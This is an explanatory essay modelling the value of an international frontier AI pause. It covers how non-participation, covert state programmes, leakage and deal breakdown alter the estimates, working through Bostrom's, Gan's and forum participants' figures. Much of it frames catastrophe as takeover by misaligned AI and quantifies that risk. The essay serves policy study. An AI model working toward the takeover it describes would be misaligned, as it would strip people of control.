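# Compliance, evasion and leakage assumptions in models of an international AI pause

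## What an estimate of a pause's value assumes about participation and cheating

A frontier AI pause is a temporary halt to the development of AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given date and to the few companies that build them.) A single company or country could pause alone. In an international pause, several governments agree to stop developers on their territory from building stronger models, and to check that the other governments do the same. Models already in use would normally stay in use.

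The case for a pause is that it would give researchers more time to learn how to keep AI systems under control and governments more time to set up oversight. Weighing that benefit against the downsides requires a number, and the natural one is the *pause value*, which is how much a pause would lower the probability of catastrophe compared with no pause. "Catastrophe" here mostly means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, though definitions vary.

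Suppose an analyst estimates that a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 8% (both figures are invented). That estimate is for a pause that works. It leaves open whether China signs, whether a government that signed keeps a secret programme running, and whether the pause collapses in its third year. The analyst has to assume something about each of these, and the assumptions can change the estimate a lot.

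### Pausing and pacing in 2026

Two proposals from the summer and autumn of 2026 made the question practical. In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario whose "Plan A" is an international deal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Its six authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, acknowledged in Axios' *First look* that the audience for such a plan is "probably not going to listen".

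The other proposal came from employees of frontier AI companies, who published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, put the number of signatures at 1,324. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They said nobody was slowing down already because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the letter, set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, then limits that companies in democratic countries agree among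 themselves, then coordination with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Neither the letter nor the essay calls for a pause. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) distinguish pacing from pausing and racing with a model in which two firms each pick a development speed between zero and one. Racing is speed one, pausing is speed zero, and pacing means advancing only as fast as safety work does.

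Estimates of a slowdown's value have the same weak points as estimates of a halt's. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies shift most of their computing power from research on new capabilities to uses such as serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year, though they call this estimate rough. Their scheme depends on companies disclosing how they use their computers and an independent auditor checking the disclosures. If a large developer stays out or the auditor misses something, the delay will be shorter.

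### Why the limit usually falls on computing power

Building a frontier model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and a great many specialised chips. Algorithms are information that anyone can copy and no inspector can count, whereas chips are expensive physical objects.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the supply chain for these chips is narrow enough to monitor, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blogger's guide to the AI Futures Project's proposal, says that the relevant companies and factories are all in the United States, China or states closely tied to them. It also says that most existing chips are in data centres that draw whole power plants' worth of electricity, and that sellers' customer records can be used to trace the rest.

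*Frontier compute* is the computing power needed to develop a frontier model. Analysts measure stocks of it in *H100-equivalents* (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A chip with three times the H100's performance counts as 3 H100e, so treaty drafters and analysts can add up hardware of different makes and ages.

A ceiling on frontier compute would constrain developers quickly. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If developers would otherwise have stayed on that trend, a cap at the size of today's largest training run would leave them after one year with about a quarter of the compute they would have had, and after two years with about a seventeenth.

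In the same dataset, the United States held about 75% of supercomputer performance and China 15%, which is why so much of the discussion concerns these two countries. These are shares of the dataset, which is not a census. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China higher, at nine to one. On either figure, an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the world's frontier compute, and one without the United States would cover little of it. Scher and Thiergart point out that policy can partly shape participation, because the more export controls concentrate the chips in a few places, the fewer governments need to join.

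The designers of a pause must choose how low to set the compute threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) recommends focusing on industrial-scale compute, partly to guard against the side effects of regulating everyone's computers. Scher and Thiergart worry that a ban gives a determined state a reason to work below whatever threshold the inspectors use, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites. A higher threshold is easier to agree on but leaves more compute uncounted.

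What a project can do also depends on *diffusion*, the spread of algorithms, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other know-how from the leading developer to those behind it. Diffusion lets a project with few chips do more than its hardware suggests. It also means that a leader who slows down leaves its followers with less to draw on. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect American pacing to slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal.

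### Four ways a pause can fall short

People who doubt that a pause would work often have different failures in mind, and an assumption that addresses one may not address the others.

**A country never joins.** It violates no commitment, and its developers carry on as they would have without the agreement. How much this matters depends on how much frontier compute the country has and how far it is behind the leader. Inspections under the agreement don't help, because inspectors have no right to visit sites in that country.

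**A member cheats in secret.** This is *evasion*, and the hidden programme is a *covert project*. Either the state runs it, or someone within the state does, possibly without the government's knowledge. Scher and Thiergart consider the risk of defection substantial, because some parties may see a strategic benefit in it, and they design their checks to deal with cheating by a well-resourced state. An estimate needs the chance that a covert project exists, its size in H100e, and how long it runs before somebody finds it. The time to discovery also affects whether members comply at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when each side sees the other's progress only after a delay.

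**Activity leaks outside.** *Leakage* is development that continues, speeds up or relocates outside the pause because of it. A laboratory might move abroad, or a foreign rival might spend more. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (ABC News, 2026) gives the second risk as the reason for the global step in Amodei's plan, since Chinese companies might accelerate while American ones hold back. The *leakage rate*, a measure climate economists use for carbon emissions, is the increase outside divided by the reduction inside. If members cut their frontier development by 100 units and outsiders add 25 in response, the rate is 25%.

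Leakage includes only the change that a pause causes in a non-member's programme, not the whole programme. A country that stays out and continues exactly as before has a leakage rate of zero, however dangerous its programme is. If Lifland and colleagues are right about diffusion, the rate could be negative, because outsiders who depend on the leader's discoveries would slow down too.

**Deal breakdown** is the open collapse of the deal. A government announces that it is leaving, or the members relax enforcement until the rules have little effect. Everybody can see this, so the other members can respond at once, whereas a covert project gives its owner a head start. The AI Futures Project covers covert projects and the decline of the deal in separate supplements to its plan.

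One of these failures can cause another. The agreement could end if a covert project is discovered, or if a rival outside it is visibly catching up. An analyst who gives each failure its own probability and multiplies them together is assuming that the failures are independent.

### The accounting

Four quantities are enough to see what these assumptions do to an estimate. Let P0 be the probability of catastrophe with no pause. Let PH be the probability if governments try a pause and it holds, and PF the probability if they try one and it fails. Let q be the chance that it holds. The risk from trying is then an average of PH and PF, weighted by q, and the pause value is whatever remains when that average comes off P0:

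Pause value = P0 − q·PH − (1 − q)·PF

All three probabilities have to cover the same period, which should be long. Otherwise a pause gets credit merely for delaying the danger until after the period ends. PH will not be zero, because the pause will eventually end and because, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that have already outpaced safety measures remain dangerous while development is paused.

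The simplest assumption is that a failed pause leaves risk where it would have been without one, so PF = P0. The formula then becomes q·(P0 − PH), and the pause's value is proportional to q. If a pause that is certain to hold removes 12 percentage points of risk, one with an even chance of holding removes an expected 6. On this assumption, a failed pause does no harm, so before counting costs, a pause is worth trying however unlikely compliance is.

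Matters change if a failed pause leaves the world worse off than no pause, so that PF is greater than P0. Rearranged, the formula reads

Pause value = q·(P0 − PH) − (1 − q)·(PF − P0)

where the first term is the gain from success and the second is the damage from failure. The two cancel at a break-even chance of

q* = (PF − P0) / (PF − PH)

and below q* the attempt adds risk. (This takes for granted that a pause which holds does lower the risk, so that PH is below P0.) A handy way to read q* is through odds. The odds of success have to be better than the ratio of the damage to the gain. If failure would do half as much harm as success would do good, the pause needs odds of at least one to two, which is a one-in-three chance.

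Suppose, using invented numbers, that P0 = 20%, PH = 8%, PF = 25% and q = 0.6. The pause value is then 20 − 4.8 − 10 = 5.2 percentage points, less than half the 12 points it would be if the pause were certain to hold. The break-even chance is 5/17, or about 29%. The table keeps P0 and PH fixed and varies PF and q.

| Risk if the pause fails (PF) | Pause value at q = 0.9 | at q = 0.6 | at q = 0.3 | Break-even q* |
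|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11.3 points | 9.2 points | 7.1 points | none |
| 20% (equal to P0) | 10.8 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 25% | 10.3 | 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 9.8 | 3.2 | −3.4 | 0.45 |

When the pause is very likely to hold, PF hardly matters, and the results in the left-hand column span only 1.5 points. At q = 0.3 they span 10.5 points, and the sign changes. So two people who are equally pessimistic about compliance can still disagree about whether to try a pause if only one of them thinks a failed pause is harmless.

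Not all four failures belong under 1 − q. A country that never joined the pause can keep developing AI while every member complies, and leakage occurs because members comply. Both raise PH. In the example, if outside activity raises PH from 8% to 12%, the pause value falls from 5.2 points to 2.8 and the break-even chance rises from 29% to 38%, even with no cheating.

Evasion and breakdown do affect q, but the effect of evasion depends on what "holds" means. An analyst might say that the pause holds only if nobody cheats, or that it holds as long as no cheating gets far enough to matter. The strict definition gives a lower q and a milder PF, because most of the failures it counts are small. Either definition works if the analyst uses it for both q and PF. Taking q from the lenient definition and PF from the strict one makes the pause look better than it is, and the opposite mixture makes it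 look worse.

How PF compares with P0 is a matter of judgment, since no international pause of this kind has been tried. The main reason to put PF higher is that careful actors may lose ground to careless ones. Parrack, who thinks the United States has room to slow down, still considers two such objections: that export controls might fail during the slowdown, and that China might pull ahead by accident. The main reason to put PF lower is that even a pause that fails after two years provides two extra years. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Larsen and Dean are less hopeful about the year that their own proposal would add. They think it is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put something more durable in place.

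The formula also helps explain how Amodei can consistently support pacing but oppose a pause. In its terms, he is claiming that q is low for a full stop when he calls it "infeasible", and his insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first is mostly a claim that PF is high. Someone can hold both views and still favour a milder slowdown, if it is more likely to hold and does less harm when it fails. The formula leaves out his other objection, that a pause would delay AI's benefits, because pause value counts only the risk of catastrophe.

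## Estimates that take a working pause as given

Pause value leaves out the harm of delay, which can be large because people keep dying of disease and old age while they wait for an AI that might cure them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) weighs this harm against the safety gained by waiting. He considers only people alive today and asks when someone acting on their behalf should launch superintelligence. They would live an average of 40 more years without it, and about 1,400 if the launch goes well and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

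### A planner who can choose the delay

In Bostrom's basic model, a launch today ends in catastrophe with probability p0, and safety research cuts that probability by a fixed fraction g each year. After T years of waiting, the probability is p0·(1 − g)^T. These two probabilities correspond to P0 and PH in the accounting formula. With invented inputs of 20% for p0 and 10% for g, a two-year wait lowers the risk to 16.2%, so the pause value is 3.8 percentage points.

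The chance that the pause holds, q, is 1 throughout, so a planner who chooses a pause of T years always gets one. Bostrom's more elaborate versions also assume that the pause holds and that nobody else launches during it. In these versions, safety research goes fastest just after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) becomes available, and the best plan is often to pause at that point for some months or a few years.

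A 2024 economics paper by Jones, which Bostrom summarises, models a similar choice. A planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom also cites an extension of this model that lets the planner pause first. In one exercise, a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and the AI then delivers 30% growth a year. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer. Even then, either the planner must care a good deal about the distant future or the pause must cut the risk to 0.9%. Otherwise, delaying growth lowers welfare by more than the added safety raises it.

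The extension also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling to about 0.6% after five years and 0.27% after thirteen. In August 2025 its author announced that the code had found local optima rather than the best pause overall. The original table is still in place but omits worthwhile pauses that the corrected code finds, so a zero in that table is not evidence against pausing. The author also concedes that a pause without investment in safety is unlikely to make AI safer, and that the model omits political realities. As in Bostrom's model, q is 1 and PF, the risk after a failed attempt, is absent.

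### Bostrom's fourteen ways a pause could go wrong

Bostrom acknowledges that his models treat timing as something that can be freely chosen, although nobody fully controls it, and that the results do not on their own imply any policy. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the effort to get one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. The table paraphrases them in his order. The right-hand column adds a classification that is not in his list.

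| What goes wrong | Where the harm arises |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, people conclude that it was pointless, and they resist a later one that would have helped | A pause that holds |
| The call for a pause produces badly designed or incomplete rules, which add cost and box-ticking but leave the real risks alone | The attempt alone |
| Development carries on elsewhere: underground, among less scrupulous developers or in less cooperative states | A pause with holes |
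| A national-security exemption pushes AI work into the military, with less oversight, more risk of coups and perhaps less competent alignment work | A pause with holes |
| Nobody heeds the call, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility | The attempt alone |
| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance, and geopolitical competition intensifies | The attempt alone |
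| Parties to an international agreement cheat through covert programmes, or accusations of cheating set off a conflict | A pause with holes |
| Recession and pessimism follow, people see the world as a fight over fixed resources, and conflict grows | A pause that holds |
| The world spends longer exposed to existing AI, and to other dangers, that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce | A pause that holds |
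| Enforcement brings a strong control apparatus, and the future turns more totalitarian | A pause that holds |
| Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends, in a world with no practice at living with weaker systems (or dangerous models end up running on consumer hardware) | A pause that holds |
| Agitation breeds extremism and polarisation, and institutions can no longer pass nuanced safety policy | The attempt alone |
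| Supporters of AI push back, and leading companies and AI authorities play down the risk and sideline safety researchers | The attempt alone |
| A brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban, formally or by endless extension | A pause that holds |

Cheating gets one entry, the seventh. Bostrom gives it no probability, no size and no time to detection, and it does not enter his equations. (The ninth does, in part. His models count the deaths from other causes that pile up during a delay, and one version doubles that death rate once AGI is available.)

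One online reply to the list argued that bad rules, relocation, military exemptions and cheating are ways of failing to get a pause rather than drawbacks of having one, and that they don't show that racing ahead is safer. It said the same of the leap in capabilities after a pause, because a real pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms.

This is a fair point about definitions, but every failure that the definition excludes makes a "real" pause harder to get. An agreement that also halts chip design and algorithm research, with no exemption for the military, is much harder to reach than one that halts only large training runs. PH improves, but q falls. The definition also leaves the question of PF unanswered. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against pausing, raises that question for people who propose a partial pause as a stop-gap until a global one arrives: if the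 global one never comes, will the world be worse off than with no pause at all?

There are arguments in both directions. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that attempts at restraint can do more harm than good, for example by unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes. Bostrom says that even unsuccessful calls for a pause might bring more money for safety research and more serious preparation, which would put PF below P0. Neither gives a figure.

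The reply's main argument also doesn't address the other five harms that can follow from a pause everybody obeys. It answered those separately, arguing for example that controls on nuclear material have not produced a totalitarian world. If that answer is wrong and permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe, the harm belongs in PH and better compliance won't remove it.

Bostrom comes nearer to discussing q when he compares kinds of pause. A developer with a lead can use some of it to take precautions without anyone else's agreement, but that pause ends when a competitor catches up, and he estimates current leads at a few months. An international prohibition could last much longer, but without tight enforcement he expects development to continue in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes run by members that defect. He thinks the United States and China might manage a more modest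 pause, temporarily suspending large training runs while inspectors confirm that the biggest sites are idle.

### When a month of pause is worth having

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives an exact condition under which a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe. The model has a single AI company at the frontier, which divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The *hazard rate* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over that time is 1 − e^(−H).

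Part of the hazard comes from operating the current model and part from moving up to a stronger one. A pause stops the second part while the first continues. If the company afterwards resumes exactly the path it would have followed, a pause lowers the risk when

m·A(t) > w(t)

Here A(t) is the total hazard remaining at time t, and m is the safety knowledge gained per month of pause, measured as roughly the fraction by which it reduces later hazard. The monthly hazard of waiting with the current model is w(t).

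Gan's worked example covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The AI Futures Project estimated a 75% chance of catastrophe over this period if development continues at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.00235, the first month of pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. A 12-month pause lowers it to 0.511, which reduces the probability of catastrophe to 40%.

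The 40% is an input to Gan's model, not a result. The AI Futures Project guessed that a 40% chance of catastrophe would remain under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan represented this regime as a twelve-month pause and chose m so that the model would return 40%. Gan says that the scenario's numbers are judgments, not estimates.

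Under this condition, even a perfectly obeyed pause can leave PH above P0 if safety research achieves nothing, because m is then zero and the pause only prolongs exposure to the current model. Pausing late can also make things worse. In the example, if safety research continues at its usual share of computing power, a pause that starts after about month 16 of the 18 no longer helps, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

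Gan models a more demanding policy, in which the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then repeats the full-speed development path a year late with the spare computing power still going to safety. Even if the productivity of safety research is only 0.69 times Gan's fitted value, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed. At the fitted value, it leaves a 2% risk.

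Gan assumes throughout that the company obeys the rule, and asks only what the rule can then achieve. So q is 1 again, and PF does not appear. Rivals appear only as a deadline. No milestone may arrive more than twelve months late, because a rival would need about that long to catch up. Gan's "guarantee" means that the promise holds for every level of research productivity the regulator can't rule out. It offers no protection against evasion. Gan also acknowledges that enforcement in the model is idealised, and that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. That difficulty is a large gap for a rule whose intended benefit is safety research.

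The example has only one frontier, so a pause acts on all the future hazard. If a fifth of that hazard (an invented figure) instead came from projects that ignored the pause and learned nothing from the safety research, the twelve-month pause would leave a risk of about 50% instead of 40%, and its value would fall from 35 percentage points to 25. The starting risk matters even more. Gan mentions a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. If the example's hazard is scaled down to that level, the same pause cuts the risk from 25% to about 10%, a value of 15 points with full compliance.

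### Guesses from forum threads

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2040*, estimated the benefits of a one-year pause in the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), replying to its argument against regulating AI. He thought a one-year pause "right around the time of AGI" would bring "something like 50% of the benefits of a 10-year pause", but called this "just an initial guess, not super stable". He also thought the one-year pause would improve the chances of AGI going well by "double-digit percentage points at least".

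Kokotajlo's guess is conditional on a pause happening, which implies a q of 1. His own q was evidently low, since he wrote elsewhere in the thread that he would be quite happy with a pause but didn't expect one, because the corporations were too powerful. He worried about failure, particularly rules that would spare the big companies, but he put no number on PF.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, answered that his own probability of doom was not much higher than 10%, which left little room for any policy to lower it by ten points or more. He held that a one-year pause has to reduce the risk by more than the ordinary yearly death rate of about 0.7%. He thought a pause could plausibly do so, but doubted the mechanisms people had proposed. The two men disagree about P0 and about what researchers would do with the year, and compliance plays little part in their disagreement.

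If Kokotajlo is right about the ratio, it has a consequence for the choice of length. Suppose that a failed pause does neither good nor harm. Ten years is then the better aim only if a ten-year pause is more than half as likely to hold as a one-year pause. (A ten-year agreement that collapses after a year might still deliver the first half of the benefit, provided it started at the right moment.)

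A contributor to another thread argued for a two-year pause, starting when AI can do all the relevant safety work, but only if the step from there to vastly superhuman AI would otherwise be very quick. The contributor said that without a pause, researchers might have a few months at that stage with perhaps 7% of the effort going to safety, while a pause could give them two years at perhaps 70%. The contributor put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 30% and thought the pause would cut it by around a half, or maybe a third. Ignoring the conditions on when the pause would happen, these figures give a pause value of 10 to 15 percentage points.

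The contributor acknowledged "serious implementation difficulties" but asked the reader to suppose a reasonable job of implementation, so the implied q is 1 here too. The estimate would still favor a pause at a much lower q if failure did no harm. By the contributor's own reckoning, a one-fortieth cut in takeover risk justifies a year's delay, so a one-twentieth cut justifies two. A pause that would cut the risk by a third to a half if it held would therefore need only a 10% to 15% chance of holding. The result is far more sensitive to PF, which the contributor did not give. If a failed attempt raised the risk from 30% to 35%, the pause would need a 25% to 33% chance of holding just to avoid increasing the risk overall.

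### Whether a label is enough

All these estimates are defensible, because it is reasonable to ask what a working pause would achieve, and an analyst who labels the answer as conditional misleads nobody. It can even help to estimate a pause's effect separately from the chance of getting one. In another forum discussion, a contributor guessed that a well-done one-year pause by a fairly competent company would reduce the risk from around 40% to 20%, and asked separately how much any strategy would change the chance of getting such a pause. The contributor preferred to aim for one year rather than twenty, largely because one year is so much easier to get.

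However, estimates sometimes appear without their assumptions. Gan states the compliance assumption in the body of the paper, but the abstract compares 8% with 75% without mentioning it. Bostrom does better: his abstract warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

A well-labelled estimate still can't settle whether to attempt a pause without a figure for PF, and none of these has one.

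Borrowing q from another source is also risky, because q depends on what the pause demands. Under the policy behind Gan's 8%, customers receive nothing for thirty months. A company would have strong reasons to break such a rule, so a chance of compliance judged for a milder pause doesn't apply. The label therefore has to describe the pause closely enough for someone else to judge whether it would hold, including how much cheating it could survive. Kokotajlo's comment doesn't specify whether his one-year pause means that nobody anywhere trains a stronger model or that the largest American and Chinese sites stand idle.

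## A leader that pauses while a rival races on

Bostrom's planner and the company in Gan's paper on risk ceilings both pause in a world where nobody else is building anything. The usual objection to an American pause is that China would carry on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to the model behind the 75% and 40% figures, and works out the global risk when the country in front stops and the country behind doesn't. (The paper goes on to pauses that bind both countries, where the problem is secret cheating.)

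Gan calls the two countries the leader and the follower. The follower never joins the pause, and the leader pauses for as long as it planned to. In the accounting formula, q is therefore 1 again, but PH now includes whatever danger the follower creates.

### One country's takeoff

Like Gan's ceilings paper, the model covers the takeoff from fully automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Capability, written F, is an index that runs from 0 at the start of that stretch to 1 at the end. A country's developers divide their computing power K among customers, capability research and safety research, and K doubles every six months whatever they do with it. Capability rises at the rate

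dF/dt = φ(F)·(x·K)^ε

where x is the share of compute in capability research and φ(F) is how productive that research is when models of capability F help with it. Gan sets ε at one half, so it takes four times the compute to double the pace, and has φ grow tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1. Growing compute and better research tools compound each other. At full speed the upper half of the index takes only the last three months.

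Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ·y(s)

Here σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5% of compute, and Gan uses a value of 0.086. The multiplier y(s) adjusts σ for any other share s. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share, so returns diminish quickly. A leader that pauses and moves all its capability research compute into safety raises the safety share elevenfold, from 5% to 55%, but learns only about 2.2 times as fast.

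The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

Here h(F) is *state hazard*, the monthly danger from operating current models, and k(F) is *step hazard*, the danger from each unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by a factor of e^(−S). A year of research at the usual share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. During a pause only state hazard remains, and it falls as safety knowledge grows.

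Gan splits the full-speed hazard equally between the two kinds and puts three quarters of the total in the upper half of the index, so most of the hazard at full speed falls in the final three months.

### The follower

The follower's capability, F_B, changes at the rate

dF_B/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ·(F − F_B)

The a term represents the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute grows (hence e^(γt)) and as its models improve. The δ term represents diffusion, in which know-how from the leader closes a fraction δ of the gap between them each month. Diffusion stops if the follower draws ahead, because the follower then has nobody to learn from.

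The follower starts six months behind the leader, which puts it slightly below F = 0. Until it reaches 0, it carries no risk of catastrophe in the model. Its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

Gan fixes the follower's programme in advance, so the follower never spends more in response to the pause. The pause affects it only through diffusion, which falls towards zero as the gap closes, and this makes the leakage rate negative by construction. If the follower's government saw the pause as an opportunity and spent heavily, it would catch up sooner than the model predicts.

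### Why a six-month lead takes twelve months to lose

Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The difference comes from diffusion, including distillation (training on another model's outputs).

Gan derives the relation between the two numbers for a simplified follower, whose own research runs at a constant speed a. Let G be the gap and G0 its size when the leader halts. The follower then closes the gap at the speed of its own research plus diffusion:

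dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Own research takes a fixed amount off the gap each month, and diffusion takes a fixed fraction of what is left. The quantity G + a/δ therefore shrinks at the steady rate δ, which gives

G(t) = (G0 + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G reaches zero. Call that time T*. Setting G(T*) = 0 and rearranging,

e^(−δT*) = (a/δ)/(G0 + a/δ) = 1/(1 + u), where u = δG0/a

and taking logarithms gives the *catch-up time*

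T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, it was moving at speed a + δG0, so its lag in months (the leader's "raw lead") was G0/(a + δG0). Dividing T* by the raw lead leaves a formula in u alone:

T*/raw lead = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

Without diffusion, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on diffusion. If the follower takes twelve months to close a six-month lead, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

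Suppose, for example, that the gap is 100 units and the follower initially covers 16.7 units a month, which puts it six months behind. If u is 3.9, 13.3 of those monthly units come from diffusion and 3.4 from the follower's own research. By the time the follower has closed half the gap, diffusion has dropped to 6.6 units a month and its total speed to 10. At the end, only the 3.4 units a month from its own research are left. The second half of the gap therefore takes much longer to close than the first, and the whole gap takes twelve months.

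In the full model the follower's own research accelerates during the chase, so Gan fits a and δ together to the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time. The fitted δ is 10.6% of the gap per month, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. (Putting these values into the constant-speed formula would give a catch-up time of about 16 months. The acceleration takes off the other four.)

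The 81% follows from the two judgments by Lifland and colleagues if the equation is right, but nobody has measured it. It is also sensitive to those judgments. In the constant-speed version, if the catch-up time stays the same, a raw lead of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the progress, and a lead of eight months implies 58%.

The fit also implies a very weak follower. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at 13.1% of the leader's full-speed pace. Because pace scales with the square root of compute, the leader would match that pace with 1.7% (0.131²) of its compute, which implies a compute advantage of nearly sixty to one. The estimates in the first section put the American compute advantage over China between five to one and nine to one, which under the same square-root rule would let China's own research run at 33% to 45% of the American pace.

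The two figures can be reconciled, because national chip totals differ from compute for frontier research and Chinese developers may get less out of each chip. But if the follower's own research is stronger than the fit implies, the follower would catch up in less than a year. Gan models stronger followers by keeping the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed and lowering diffusion to compensate. A follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 42% catches up in 7.6 months. A compute ratio of nine to one falls between the two cases, so the leader could pause for eight or nine months before losing its lead.

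### Whether the first arrival ends the danger

The model needs a *closure rule*, an assumption about what happens to the follower's programme if the leader finishes first with its AI under control. Gan uses two. Under *first-arrival closure*, the baseline, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either reaches F = 1. Under *independent closure*, each country continues to generate hazard until it reaches F = 1 itself.

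If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80% under first-arrival closure and 99% under independent closure. If the leader instead pauses for twelve months at the start and puts its research compute into safety, the probabilities fall to 29% and 94%. The pause value is therefore 51 percentage points under first-arrival closure and 5 under independent closure.

The timing explains the difference. During the pause the leader gains enough safety knowledge to cut all its later hazard by almost 90%. The follower reaches F = 0 just as the pause ends, so by construction it does no harm before then. The leader then has four times the compute it started with and makes up much of the lost time. Gan's paper on risk ceilings calculates that a year's pause at the start delays the finish by only about five months. Under first-arrival closure the follower is therefore dangerous for less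 than a year, mostly at low capability, and accounts for 10 of the 29 points.

Independent closure also counts everything the follower does after the leader has finished. Diffusion then has a large gap to close, so know-how from the leader moves the follower quickly through the most dangerous capability levels, however cautious the leader itself is. The follower also learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

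Gan describes first-arrival closure as a substantive assumption, not a result of the model, and suggests that a "defensive intervention" by the winner might bring it about. This is a demanding assumption, because the winner would have to be willing and able to stop another government's AI programme, or make it safe, within months of finishing its own. The intervention would also have to work if the follower won, since the rule applies to whichever country arrives first. Even so, independent closure looks too pessimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that a country with AI better than any human expert has no effect on the safety of the country behind it.

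Gan tests a milder possibility, in which the follower's programme runs to completion but its safety improves.

| Independent closure | Follower learns at half the leader's rate | Follower learns at the leader's usual rate | Half rate, plus half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
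| Leader limits research to 7.7% of compute, with 25% for safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

In a race, a safer follower barely helps, because there is too little time for its knowledge to build up. It helps much more with a pause. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the pause value under independent closure rises from 5 points to 47, nearly as much as under first-arrival closure. The leader may therefore gain a lot from pausing without stopping the follower, as long as it shares what it has learned. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies publish the code and results of their required safety research. Their aim is to discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work, but publication would also give the follower the results.

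### Slowing down instead of stopping

Lifland and colleagues list several ways to pace American companies, of which a pause is the crudest. Gan models versions of their proposals in which the follower races. The middle columns of the table split the first-arrival figure by the country where the catastrophe starts, and don't always add up to it exactly because of rounding.

| What the leader does | First-arrival closure | From the leader | From the follower | Independent closure |
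|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67 | 13 | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, research compute goes to safety | 29% | 19 | 10 | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 53 | 18 | 96% |
| Fixes research at 5% of compute and safety at 25% | 41% | 11 | 31 | 86% |
| Fixes research at 0.85% and safety at 25% | 67% | 4 | 64 | 67% |
| Raises safety to 25% at customers' expense, research unchanged | 57% | 41 | 16 | 99% |
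| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49 | 47 | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51 | 36 | 97% |

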